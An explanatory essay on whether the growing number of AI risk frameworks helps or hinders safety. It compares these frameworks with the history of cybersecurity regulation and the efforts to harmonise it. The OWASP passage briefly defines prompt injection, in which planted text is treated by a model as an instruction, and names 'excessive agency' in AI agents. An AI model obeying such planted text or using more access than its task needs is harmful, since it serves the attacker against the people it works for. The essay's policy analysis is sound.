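# Does the proliferation of AI risk frameworks help or hinder safety?

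## What is an AI risk framework, and how many are there?

An AI risk framework is a document that tells an organisation how to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups, nonprofits and AI companies all publish them. Some frameworks deal with everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. Others deal with risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as the possibility that one helps somebody make a biological weapon. Most are voluntary, though governments have begun to write parts of them into law. There are now hundreds of frameworks, or more than a thousand by some counts.

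People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that growth makes AI safer. A new framework may contain a better method for finding a dangerous fault, which other organisations can then copy. It may also be one more document that a safety team has to read, compare with the others and report against, which takes time away from testing models. There is relevant evidence from cybersecurity, which went through a similar expansion earlier, and from economists' long study of competing standards. But much of the argument about AI goes wrong before anyone considers that evidence, because people count different things and use the word "framework" for documents that do different jobs.

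### The kinds of document

The usual American example is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science and technical guidance. NIST released it in January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. Any organisation can choose to use it, and there is no pass or fail. The framework divides the work into four functions. A company assigns responsibility for AI risk (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests it (measure), and decides what to do about the results (manage). NIST also writes "profiles", which adapt the framework to one technology or sector. It has since added one for generative AI, and in April 2026 it began work on another for critical infrastructure.

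A control is a single safeguard, such as multi-factor login for staff who can access a model's files, or a test that a model must pass before release. A framework improves safety only through controls, because discussing risks thoroughly without changing anything doesn't make a company safer.

In ordinary speech the AI RMF is a "standard", but specialists use the word more narrowly. NIST's slide presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies write from standards, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines as documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a standard in this sense. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records through which an organisation supervises its AI. Because the requirements apply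 to the organisation, conformity shows that a company has a process for managing AI but does not show how safe any particular model is.

ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements, so an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them and issue a certificate. A separate ISO standard sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and national accreditation bodies vouch for these certifiers. *ISO 42001 Explained*, a guide from the certification company DQS, describes this accreditation system as still being set up.

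Security specialists use a shorter kind of document that lists known dangers. The nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) has long published lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) gives attack scenarios and remedies for each entry. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first. In this attack, someone plants text that the model then treats as an instruction. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, is a larger catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP (2026) cross-references its ten risks to ATLAS and to NIST's guidance.

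Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually also have their own frontier safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Each developer writes and applies its own framework and can amend it.

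The European Union's AI Act is a law, so every company within its scope must comply, and authorities can fine those that don't.

These categories overlap. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, sorts AI governance instruments into seven types but warns that the boundaries between them are not firm. He classes the AI RMF as an organisational standard, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, though NIST's own presenters would not. He also notes that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once a law refers to it. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to how binding it is, and a count that combines documents with different kinds of titles will include both a long statute and a ten-item list.

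### What the counts contain

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy et al., 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, is the fullest attempt to measure how much these documents repeat one another. It collected more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 guidance documents by international bodies, government agencies, standards organisations, industry associations, think tanks, universities and companies. It then grouped similar practices and condensed them into 258 recommendations under 34 topics. Each recommendation has an "AI score", which shows how much of its content came from AI-specific guidance rather than older guidance on security, privacy and risk management.

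The ratio of 7,000 practices to 258 recommendations is about 27 to 1. A sequel, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), puts the starting total at 7,741, which makes the ratio 30 to 1. That ratio does not show that 29 of every 30 recommendations about AI are redundant.

For one thing, much of the material is not about AI. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* lists the 34 topics, and 16 of them fall under security, privacy, or detection and response, including network security, physical security, access control and audit logging. Security guidance is older than AI guidance and quite repetitive. When two general security manuals both call for strong passwords, this raises the CSET ratio but isn't evidence of whether the AI documents duplicate one another.

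The ratio also mixes repetition with loss of detail. If each of the 52 documents had made any given recommendation at most once, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean that the average recommendation appeared in 30 of the 52, even though these include privacy manuals and AI ethics codes. That is hard to believe. It is more likely that single documents contributed several specific instructions, which the researchers combined into one general recommendation. The sequel also suggests that detail was lost, since it adds more than 1,200 resources to explain how an organisation might carry out the 258 recommendations.

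A smaller number from the same study is more useful. CSET estimated that an organisation wanting the scope of the condensed list would otherwise need seven or more existing frameworks, with over 900 recommendations between them. Nine hundred against 258 is about 3.5 to 1. So an organisation that chose its frameworks sensibly would meet each point three or four times, which is a nuisance of a much more ordinary size than thirty. The need for seven frameworks also cuts against the idea that the documents are copies. If they were, one would do. (The scope is CSET's, and it is wide. A company with its physical security already in order could manage with fewer.)

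For documents about AI alone, the nearest comparison is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), which collected the safeguards recommended in 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them into a single taxonomy. Only 16 safeguards, 2% of the total, did not fit any category, so different groups of authors are covering much the same topics. They may still disagree about what to do, because a category such as "testing" can include two very different tests.

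Counts of standards are higher. Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a British database. ISO and its sister body the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) each accounted for more than 50. He points out that the true number is lower because the database lists some versions of a standard separately, so that one IEEE standard appears three times. The database also counts drafts and "AI-enabling" standards on subjects such as data and IT governance. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870 standards and related technical publications, including drafts. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has a smaller total, with some 40 published documents in the ISO catalogue and nearly 50 in preparation. Many of these cover data quality, terminology or the measurement of classifiers,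 and would not concern a safety team.

The largest total comes from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. It held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*. It held over 950 by October 2025, when *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 as of March 2026. Part of that rise probably reflects archivists catching up with older texts. A more important caution is that the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the archive as mostly American, mostly federal and mostly made up of government proposals, and a bill that dies in committee counts as one document, just as the EU AI Act does.

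### Documents, obligations and designs

"Proliferation" can refer to any of three quantities, and they need not move together.

The total number of documents is the easiest figure to obtain but the least informative. Schiff cites a 2010 study by Biddle and colleagues that found more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. Nobody considers this a crisis, presumably because suppliers have already dealt with most of those standards in the components they provide. A thousand AI documents could also be harmless if each organisation had to deal with only the few that concerned it.

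The number that matters to a safety team is how many obligations its own organisation has. These can come from laws, customers who want a certificate, or the company's own public promises. Overlap can make the number smaller than it looks. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestion that tables matching national frameworks to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct would show firms that compliance with one largely satisfies the others. NIST already publishes several such tables, known as crosswalks. But companies must still prove compliance, and two regulators may want the same test written up in different formats by different deadlines.

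The documents seem to contain few independent designs, meaning different ideas about how to manage AI risk, at least for general risk management. *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compared frameworks and found that all of them follow a similar process, in places a functionally equivalent one. Some of the variety is only in vocabulary. The OECD's guidance on due diligence for AI, for example, groups "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" as names for one step. Frameworks are also commonly based directly on earlier ones. ISO's guidance on AI risk follows ISO 31000, its general risk management standard, clause by clause, according to the OECD's policy catalogue. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity combines two earlier NIST frameworks, according to the National Law Review.

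If ten documents descend from one design, the ten organisations that follow them are all testing the same approach, and anything missing from the original is likely to be missing from all ten. There are signs of such shared gaps. Mylius and colleagues found that the AGORA documents paid most attention to governance failure, security weaknesses and lack of transparency, and very little to the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism community, scored 21 instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The scale ran from 0, where an instrument ignores the risk, to 3, where it has both provisions and a means of enforcing them. The average was 0.64. These are one person's judgements, and averaging over all 29 risks penalises a document meant to deal with only two or three. Even so, such a low score is hard to reconcile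 with the idea that everything has been regulated several times over. The essay found the strongest coverage of frontier risks in the companies' own voluntary policies.

More documents on a subject do not necessarily close the gap either. The ISO/IEC committee has published two documents on bias in AI systems, yet a survey summarised in ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) still lists bias among the areas where standards are lacking, insufficient or fragmented.

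### Two hypotheses

One view is that a variety of frameworks speeds learning. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best for advanced AI, so it helps if several groups try different ones and compare results. If this is right, frameworks would differ in substance, not just wording. Their developers would revise them in response to incidents and test results, soon adopting controls that worked in other frameworks and dropping those that failed. An organisation subject to several frameworks would also catch problems that any single one would miss.

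The other view is that more frameworks cause attention dilution, the loss of effort on important risks as requirements multiply. An organisation has only so many people who understand AI risk, and each added requirement takes some of their time, whether or not it makes anything safer. If this view is right, staff should spend more hours on mapping, reporting and audit and fewer on testing and repair as frameworks accumulate, with no matching fall in incidents. Small organisations should be affected first, since they have no compliance department to handle the extra work. Decoupling, where an organisation adopts a policy on paper but doesn't change its practice, should also become more common, because a team with too many requirements will satisfy the ones that are easiest to document.

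According to Tanner and colleagues' write-up for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, participants in an April 2026 workshop of the Forum for Cooperation on AI broadly agreed that the number of frameworks is not itself the problem. They saw some fragmentation as a natural by-product of working towards shared norms. The report they were considering sorted governance instruments into layers, from the most abstract to the most practical, and counted eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. The participants' remarks are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell which came from regulators and which from the companies they regulate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also regards high-level and operational frameworks as complements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and denies that fragmentation is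 a failure, but it argues that companies can learn to navigate incompatible rules, which does not mean they will learn to make AI safe.

Schiff is closer to the dilution view. He describes compliance teams facing competing standards with no good way to tell which are sound, and he fears this will lead to box-ticking, although he grants that some pluralism is useful for different sectors. Crichton and colleagues identify five faults in existing guidance. They put information overload first, followed by overlap and conflict between sources, inaccessible language, too little practical detail, and a one-size-fits-all approach. The obvious remedy for the last two is to write more documents, with more detail, for narrower audiences. CSET's own remedy began with a new framework, followed by a guide to using it. Schiff reproduces a well-known cartoon in which engineers try to replace fourteen competing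 standards with a single new one, but only add a fifteenth.

Few of these people hold either view without qualification. Some of the same workshop participants who accepted proliferation also complained that reconciling overlapping obligations takes energy away from improving the underlying practices. These positions are compatible because the learning hypothesis is about the number of independent designs, while the dilution hypothesis is about the number of obligations on one organisation. If obligations multiply while the number of designs stays small, effort is diluted without the benefit of learning from more designs. An industry could also try many designs while each company answers to only one or two. Which situation is closer to that of frontier AI is an empirical question, and the total number of documents does little to answer it.

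Revisions are a better place to look for learning, since a framework only reflects new lessons once it changes. OWASP's 2026 list is a promising case. Earlier editions relied on expert opinion, but for this one the project checked the experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents. A security executive who supports the project said the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on "excessive agency", the danger of giving an AI agent more access than its task requires. This was one group learning how to improve its own list, which it could have done without any rival lists. In the same announcement, OWASP introduced a new crosswalk and took over a new standard for controlling agents.

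NIST is also revising the AI RMF, for other reasons. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No incident or test result prompted that instruction, but organisations that built their procedures on the 2023 text will have to check them against the new one.

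## What did the growth of cybersecurity frameworks cost?

Cybersecurity is the nearest precedent for the growth of AI risk frameworks. It uses the same kinds of document, often from the same publishers, and organisations have worked with them for about twenty years longer. Nobody planned the collection as a whole. Legislators, regulators, industry groups and customers each added documents to deal with immediate problems, and seldom removed old ones.

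### How the frameworks accumulated

American law began with particular industries. Statutes of 1996 and 1999 led to security rules for health records and for customer data at financial firms. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies tell people when their data had leaked, and by 2018 every other state had its own version. A firm that operates nationally has to follow all of them. Hinchman (2024), in *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains*, told the Senate that four financial firms had raised this as a difficulty. (David Hinchman is a director at the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

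Shops that accepted payment cards had a similar problem, since each card company ran its own security programme. In 2004 five card companies agreed on a single set of requirements, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). ISO/IEC 27001, which grew out of a British standard, followed in 2005. It sets requirements for managing information security, much as ISO/IEC 42001 now does for AI. A company that meets the ISO/IEC 27001 requirements can show customers in other countries a certificate they will recognise.

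A 2002 law required federal agencies to run security programmes, and in 2005 NIST published Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls for them to choose from. By its 2013 edition the catalogue held 1,682 controls and "enhancements" (stronger versions of a control), which is a lot for a small water company. In 2014, at the White House's request, NIST published the much shorter, voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and banks. NIST meant it as a common reference, but by 2018, according to Hinchman, 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had developed their own guidance on implementing it.

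Customers also made demands. A business that keeps its data with a software supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's security, so it asks for a report from an independent accountant. The usual form is SOC 2, which the American accountants' professional body introduced around 2010. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but a supplier without one may lose the sale.

More recent rules have tended to follow attacks. After a ransomware attack forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued security directives for pipelines. The next year Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require organisations in many sectors to report serious incidents to the federal government.

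It is hard to pick out one of these additions as plainly foolish. If there is a problem, it lies in the total.

### What GAO counted

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) is the fullest count of the federal rules. GAO searched the federal code for ten phrases, such as "cybersecurity" and "information technology security", and followed leads from a government report and public comments. It found 117 regulations, from 37 agencies, that apply to private organisations in nine sectors. Eighty of them require organisations to send the government at least one of three things without being asked. Forty-eight require reports of incidents, 52 require security plans or other technical information, and 25 require the results of reviews, audits or assessments. These counts overlap because many regulations require more than one.

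GAO called the requirements only "potentially duplicative", but Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported this as "roughly 70%" of the rules containing redundant requirements. Under GAO's loose test, two regulations might overlap if both asked for the same type of report. A pipeline company's incident report and a credit union's incident report are of the same type, but no organisation files both. The analysts also had to use judgement in sorting regulations with very different structures, and they warn that the results "might not be precisely replicable".

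The count also depends on what GAO treated as one regulation. It generally counted each part of the federal code as one, but in some sectors it counted individual standards. Twelve of the 19 entries for energy are chapters of one set of security standards for the electricity grid, and only one of those chapters requires a report. Eight of the 17 entries for health care are Food and Drug Administration rules for different kinds of medical device, and a company that makes only heart monitors would probably deal with one of them. The list also includes a rule for a defunct health-records payment programme and a rule on West Coast fisheries in which cybersecurity is a side issue.

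But the count also excludes state and foreign law, private requirements such as PCI DSS and SOC 2, and documents that a company has to produce only when a regulator requests them. An international company that sells software to hospitals could easily have more requirements to meet than the ones among the 117 that apply to it. GAO established that federal agencies have written a great many rules with similar reporting duties, but not how many apply to a typical company or how much of what companies submit is repetition.

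### Fifteen rules for reporting an incident in finance

Financial services has the most incident-reporting rules of any sector, 15 out of the 48. Eight regulators issued them.

| Regulator | Rules | Main organisations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | 4 | Futures exchanges, swap trading platforms, clearing houses, swap data repositories |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 2 | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
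| Federal Reserve Board | 2 | Bank holding companies; certain payment and settlement systems |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 2 | National banks |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 2 | Stock exchanges; brokers, funds and investment advisers |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1 | Lenders and other financial firms that are not banks |
| National Credit Union Administration | 1 | Credit unions |
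| Treasury Department | 1 | Banks, for suspicious activity |

Most of these rules apply to different kinds of institution, such as credit unions, futures exchanges and national banks, so no firm is subject to all of them. Some entries in GAO's list are also the same rule. The Comptroller, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly wrote a Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule, and each issued it for the banks it supervises. The rule is therefore listed under all three regulators, though each bank has to notify only one of them.

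A large national bank with a publicly traded parent company is subject to three of the 15 rules, two from the Comptroller and one from the Treasury. The parent is subject to a fourth, from the Federal Reserve. It must also follow a fifth rule, from the SEC, on telling investors about serious incidents, which GAO lists separately because it applies to every sector. CIRCIA would add a sixth. In late September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had put a lot of attention into fitting the final CIRCIA rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

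Six is far fewer than 15, but it is still awkward during a break-in. Banking regulators expect notice within 36 hours so they can judge whether the bank can still serve its customers. CIRCIA allows 72 hours. The SEC allows four business days after the company decides the incident matters to investors, and the Treasury usually allows 30 days for a report that helps investigators trace stolen money. Each deadline starts from a different event. The bank's staff therefore have to describe one attack to several audiences, and they will probably write most of those descriptions while they or their colleagues are still getting the intruder out.

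### Four agencies' demands on the states

State governments receive sensitive data from federal agencies and must protect it in the way each agency prescribes. An older study, GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), went beyond counting rules and compared the requirements in four agencies' policies: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the criminal records division of the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration.

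GAO marked a requirement as having "conflicting parameters" if it set a specific value, such as a time limit, that differed from at least one other agency's. Across the four policies, GAO marked 390 of 680 requirements (57%) this way. The share was 49% at CMS, 60% at the IRS, 61% at the FBI and 79% at Social Security.

GAO compared only 616 of the 1,682 items in NIST's catalogue. It chose the ones where NIST leaves a blank for each agency to fill in, which is where agencies could disagree. The rate of disagreement across the agencies' policies as a whole would therefore be lower than these percentages. GAO also said that the results do not generalise to other agencies.

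"Conflicting" is a strong word for the agencies' requirements, because when requirements differ only in strictness, a state can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. For example, the agencies set different limits on failed logins before a system locks a user out. CMS set three within 15 minutes and the IRS no more than three within 120 minutes, while the FBI allowed up to five and Social Security wanted between three and five. A state that locks accounts after three failures within two hours satisfies all four. The required storage time for audit records, which show who did what on a system, ranged from one year at the FBI to ten at CMS, so a state that keeps everything for ten years also complies. The state must still pay for extra storage or more frequent checks, and its staff must work through several hundred such entries, repeat the exercise whenever an agency revises its policy,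 and explain the result to four sets of assessors.

Requirements unique to one agency were much rarer. Only 86 of the 680, about one in eight, were missing from all three of the other policies, and 54 of those belonged to CMS. One was an automated weekly scan for unauthorised equipment on the network. The agencies had drawn heavily on the same NIST catalogue, so a state that answered to all four had many different settings to meet but few additional security measures.

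The agencies might have learned something from their different settings if they had compared how well each one worked, but none of the four had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others. FBI officials said they could not share their findings. IRS officials said they had once tried reading other agencies' findings but got little from them because the assessors had examined different systems.

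The study also has some of the better cost figures, because GAO surveyed the people doing the work. Security chiefs from 50 of 55 states and territories (counting the District of Columbia) replied. Twenty-four of them estimated that the four agencies had carried out at least 188 assessments between 2016 and 2018, which cost their states $43.8 million to $67 million, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 per assessment. States gave 164 figures for the average staff time that one agency's assessment took, and 97 were above 300 hours, or about two months of one person's work. GAO's top category had no upper limit, so some assessments may have taken far longer.

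However, this is the total burden of being assessed, and the study does not separate out the part caused by disagreement between agencies. A single, consistent federal assessment would also take weeks. When asked about the differences specifically, at least 34 of the 46 officials who answered did report moderate to very great increases in time and expense, but they had an interest in the answer. On the day the study came out, NASCIO (2020), the association of state chief information officers, described harmonising federal cybersecurity rules as its top advocacy priority. The percentages are also out of date, because agencies have now carried out 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations.

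### What companies report

No equivalent comparison exists for private companies, and the evidence is mostly testimony. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) summarised two panels held that May with 12 industry representatives. One participant cited 13 regulations and another cited only one, which fits the uneven picture from finance. One participant said that an organisation in their sector could have up to seven auditors asking for the same information. A few said that organisations were spending tens of millions of dollars on compliance in some cases, and a few said it took more than 50% of their staff's time. They described companies hiring people to find and stop threats and then moving them to compliance work.

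GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), a report on another panel, records similar complaints from seven more representatives. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Both reports repeatedly mention small organisations, which often face the same rules as large ones. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, describes another GAO report, from September 2026, in which representatives of three sectors again objected to conflicting and redundant rules.

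An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that bank security executives spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance, and that some large firms may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budget submitting compliance reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, told Congress that a survey of its members' security chiefs found they spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance.

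None of this evidence comes from independent measurement. GAO chose its panellists at random, but from organisations that had already sent the government comments about cybersecurity rules, and people who are content with a rule rarely comment on it. Many of the panellists worked for trade associations, such as the American Chemistry Council and Airlines for America, whose members would save money if the rules were lighter. In the 2025 report "a few" means two to four people, so the 50% figure comes from at most four. The sources also overlap. The National Defense Industry Association supplied a panellist in 2025, and its views on the burden for small contractors also appear in the *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), a digest of public comments published by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). GAO chose its panellists partly from the organisations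 that had sent those comments.

Time spent on compliance may also overstate the burden. A security chief who tests backups because a regulator demands it is doing both compliance and security work, but a survey of time spent on "compliance" may count all of those hours as a burden. And if companies spent less time on compliance, not all of the hours saved would go to security. A few of GAO's panellists said they had struggled to get executives to invest in cybersecurity before the federal rules existed. The rules may have led those companies to fund some of the staff who now spend time on compliance.

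Even so, the complaints about added work are credible. State officials and companies both describe repeated requests for the same document and slightly different definitions of the same term, and GAO's 2020 review of the actual policies supports their accounts. How much work this added isn't well established.

There is even less evidence on the benefits. GAO did not measure whether organisations under many rules were more or less secure than those under few. According to Hinchman, staff at the White House's cyber office told GAO that it was not yet realistic to measure the outcomes of the national cybersecurity strategy, because the field as a whole had no such measures. GAO disagreed and pointed to Treasury data on ransomware-related incidents, which totalled about $886 million in 2021. Several industry panellists also wanted better measures, and one suggested checking whether a 48-hour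 reporting deadline does any more good than a 72-hour one.

### Duplication, conflict and justified difference

A company's complaint that two rules "overlap" can refer to quite different situations, and only some of them are wasteful.

The simplest problem was duplicated work. Three state security chiefs told GAO in 2020 that they had given several federal agencies the same documents, such as network diagrams, about the same computer systems. Officials had also answered similar questions about passwords in separate interviews. The extra copies gave the federal government no new information, so if the agencies had shared the first one, the states would have saved time without losing any protection.

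Two rules truly conflict when an organisation cannot obey both. The SEC faced such a conflict when it wrote its 2023 rule requiring companies to disclose incidents to investors within four business days. A Federal Communications Commission rule then barred phone companies from announcing certain breaches of customer data until seven business days after they had told law enforcement. A phone company could not obey both, so the SEC wrote an exception. Such conflicts are serious but seem to be uncommon, and most of what GAO called conflicting in 2020 was not of this kind.

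Other differences have a reason behind them. One of GAO's panellists objected that their sector already had to report incidents within an hour, and that CIRCIA would add another report within 72 hours. Electricity grid operators must report some attacks within an hour, which makes sense because other operators may need to protect themselves the same day. An agency that collects incidents from the whole economy to look for patterns can wait for a fuller account. The different deadlines are defensible, but it is less obvious why the two reports should need different forms and definitions of an incident.

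An outsider often can't tell which differences between agencies' rules are justified. GAO accepted in 2020 that agencies may have legitimate reasons for their own requirements, and the FBI and the IRS had documented their reasons. But Social Security could not produce its documentation, and CMS had no recorded reason for some of its rules. Companies are not consistent either. Tailoring rules to each sector is one way a country ends up with 117 of them, yet most of those who commented to the White House preferred sector-specific rules to uniform ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Navigating the Complexities of U.S. Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization*. Several of GAO's panellists were also wary of giving a single body authority over all the rules.

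The distinction also affects what the same rules will cost in future. Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that AI can now do much of the work that inconsistent rules create, especially where the rules are duplicative or merely burdensome. This is plausible for duplication, since current models are good at tasks like turning one incident record into six forms, but AI would not have helped the phone company. The state figures date from 2016 to 2018, before these tools existed, so they may overstate what similar requirements would cost an organisation that uses AI for its paperwork today.

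## Which attempts to harmonise cybersecurity rules worked?

Regulators and industry groups have tried four main ways of reducing this repetition. In mapping, someone makes a table of matching requirements, called a crosswalk, and leaves the rules unchanged. In a merger, the publishers of several standards replace them with one. Under mutual recognition, each authority keeps its own process but accepts the results of the others. Under central coordination, one office or council is responsible for getting the rule-writers to make their rules consistent.

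All four aim to let an organisation produce evidence once and have everyone who wants it accept it. This saves the same amount of work whether or not the shared requirements are good.

### Mapping

NIST built mapping into its Cybersecurity Framework by listing "informative references" beside each outcome, which show where other documents cover the same point. For example, one outcome is that an organisation uses threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts to determine its risk. NIST linked this to a clause of ISO/IEC 27001, three controls in its own catalogue and entries in two other guides. A company with an ISO certificate could see roughly how much of the framework it had already covered.

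NIST could publish these references without anyone's permission, but it had no power to make regulators use them. Hinchman told the Senate that officials GAO consulted for a 2018 report had said other requirements could keep organisations from adopting the framework. In 2019 GAO found that the mandatory standards for the electricity grid did not fully address the framework. Speaking for the Bank Policy Institute, Feeney (2018) complained in *Testimony of Christopher F. Feeney* that many new rules for financial firms ignored NIST's structure and used "novel approaches and different language".

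The banks responded with a much more ambitious crosswalk. In October 2016 the industry and a committee of its regulators agreed to work on one together, but the committee could not keep meeting, so the industry went ahead alone. It compared the rules with the NIST framework and ISO standards, and found that over 80% of the matches covered the same topic in different words. It then condensed overlapping provisions into "diagnostic statements", each of which a bank can answer once. The nonprofit Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) now maintains the result, the CRI Profile.

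CEMLA's *International frameworks for cyber resilience in the financial sector* (2019), a set of slides promoting the Profile, explains how it works. A bank answers up to nine questions about its importance to the economy, and the answers place it in one of four tiers. At the time, a globally important bank had 277 statements to consider and a community bank had 136. For one statement, the bank says whether it considers threat intelligence from its suppliers and other organisations in the industry. The spreadsheet lists the provisions that this answer helps to satisfy, including some from New York's financial regulator and the futures commission.

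According to the slides, the original Profile reduced more than 2,300 regulatory provisions to 286 questions, a cut of about 88%. Version 2.0 condensed over 2,500 provisions into a little over 300 statements, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Assessing Cybersecurity Resilience and Efficacy with the CRI Profile*. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that sells assessments against the Profile, reports more than 3,500 provisions and 318 statements, and gives the current version as 2.2, released in 2026. On these figures, the provisions have grown by about half since 2019 and the statements by only about 11%. New rules may mostly have repeated old topics, or CRI may have mapped more regulators' rules.

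Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0* reported that the Profile's makers hoped it would cut banks' compliance workload by a forecast 49% to 73%, depending on the bank's size. A questionnaire with 88% fewer questions doesn't necessarily take 88% less work, because one broad question may need as much evidence as several narrow ones.

Whether the Profile saves much work depends on the supervisors. The slides quote the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as saying it would base its assessments on the Profile if the industry moved to it. The ABA Banking Journal (2021), published by a bankers' association that helped develop the Profile, described it as "accepted by the regulatory community". But the following year bank groups were still urging supervisors to base their examinations on it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022).

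In its *CAT Sunset Statement*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which bank regulators coordinate, announced that it would retire its own self-assessment tool in August 2025. It named the CRI Profile as one of several resources that banks might consider, but it endorsed none of them and added that the tools "are not examination programs". A bank may therefore use the Profile to organise its answers, but examiners may still ask about matters the Profile leaves out.

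In *Testimony of Pat Warren*, Warren (2024) told Congress that banks could reuse only 30% of their examination documents six years after the Profile's launch, citing a Bank Policy Institute survey of large institutions. The institute is a lobby group with an interest in a low number, and it gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the Profile may have helped somewhat. Still, 30% is far below the 80% of matches that covered the same topic.

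In an example from the CEMLA slides, several regulators expected banks to supervise their suppliers, but the bank sent each regulator something different. The Comptroller asked for a description of outsourced software development, the Federal Reserve for documents on the "lifecycle" of supplier relationships, and the futures industry's self-regulator for the checks on critical suppliers. A crosswalk can show that these requests concern the same requirement, but the bank must still prepare three packages until the examiners change what they request.

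CRI's president, Joshua Magri, thinks complete harmonisation is probably impossible, according to FS-ISAC's *The CRI Profile*, a summary of an interview with him. He recommends "convergence", in which regulators take a common approach without writing identical rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *More Regulators Accept New Tool to Streamline Companies' Cyber Compliance* describes a stronger proposal from an international business group, which wants the G7 to make the Profile the "accepted supervisory baseline", to which countries could add their own variations.

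### Merger

The payment card companies harmonised their rules more fully and more quickly. In 2004, a single standard, PCI DSS, replaced the separate requirements of Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB, and in 2006 the five companies founded a council to maintain it. The council also approves assessors, so a large retailer can have one firm assess it once and use the report for all five brands. Most small shops fill in a questionnaire instead.

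The card companies created this arrangement through contracts, not law. They set terms for the banks that process card payments, and those banks write the terms into their contracts with shops. A shop that refuses risks fines or eventually losing the ability to take card payments. The card companies wrote the common standard and also demanded the evidence of compliance, so they had no outside regulator to persuade. They also had little reason to compete over whose security rules a shop should follow.

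When the card brands created PCI DSS, they merged only their security requirements. Each brand kept its own enforcement programme, with its own penalties and rules about which merchants need an outside assessment. PCI DSS also covers only payment card data, so a hospital that takes cards still has to follow separate rules for patient records.

Governments carried out a harder merger in the 1990s. In 1983 the US Defense Department had published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging whether a computer system was secure enough for sensitive work. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom produced a European counterpart, ITSEC, in 1990. A company could then need two evaluations to sell the same operating system to US and European governments.

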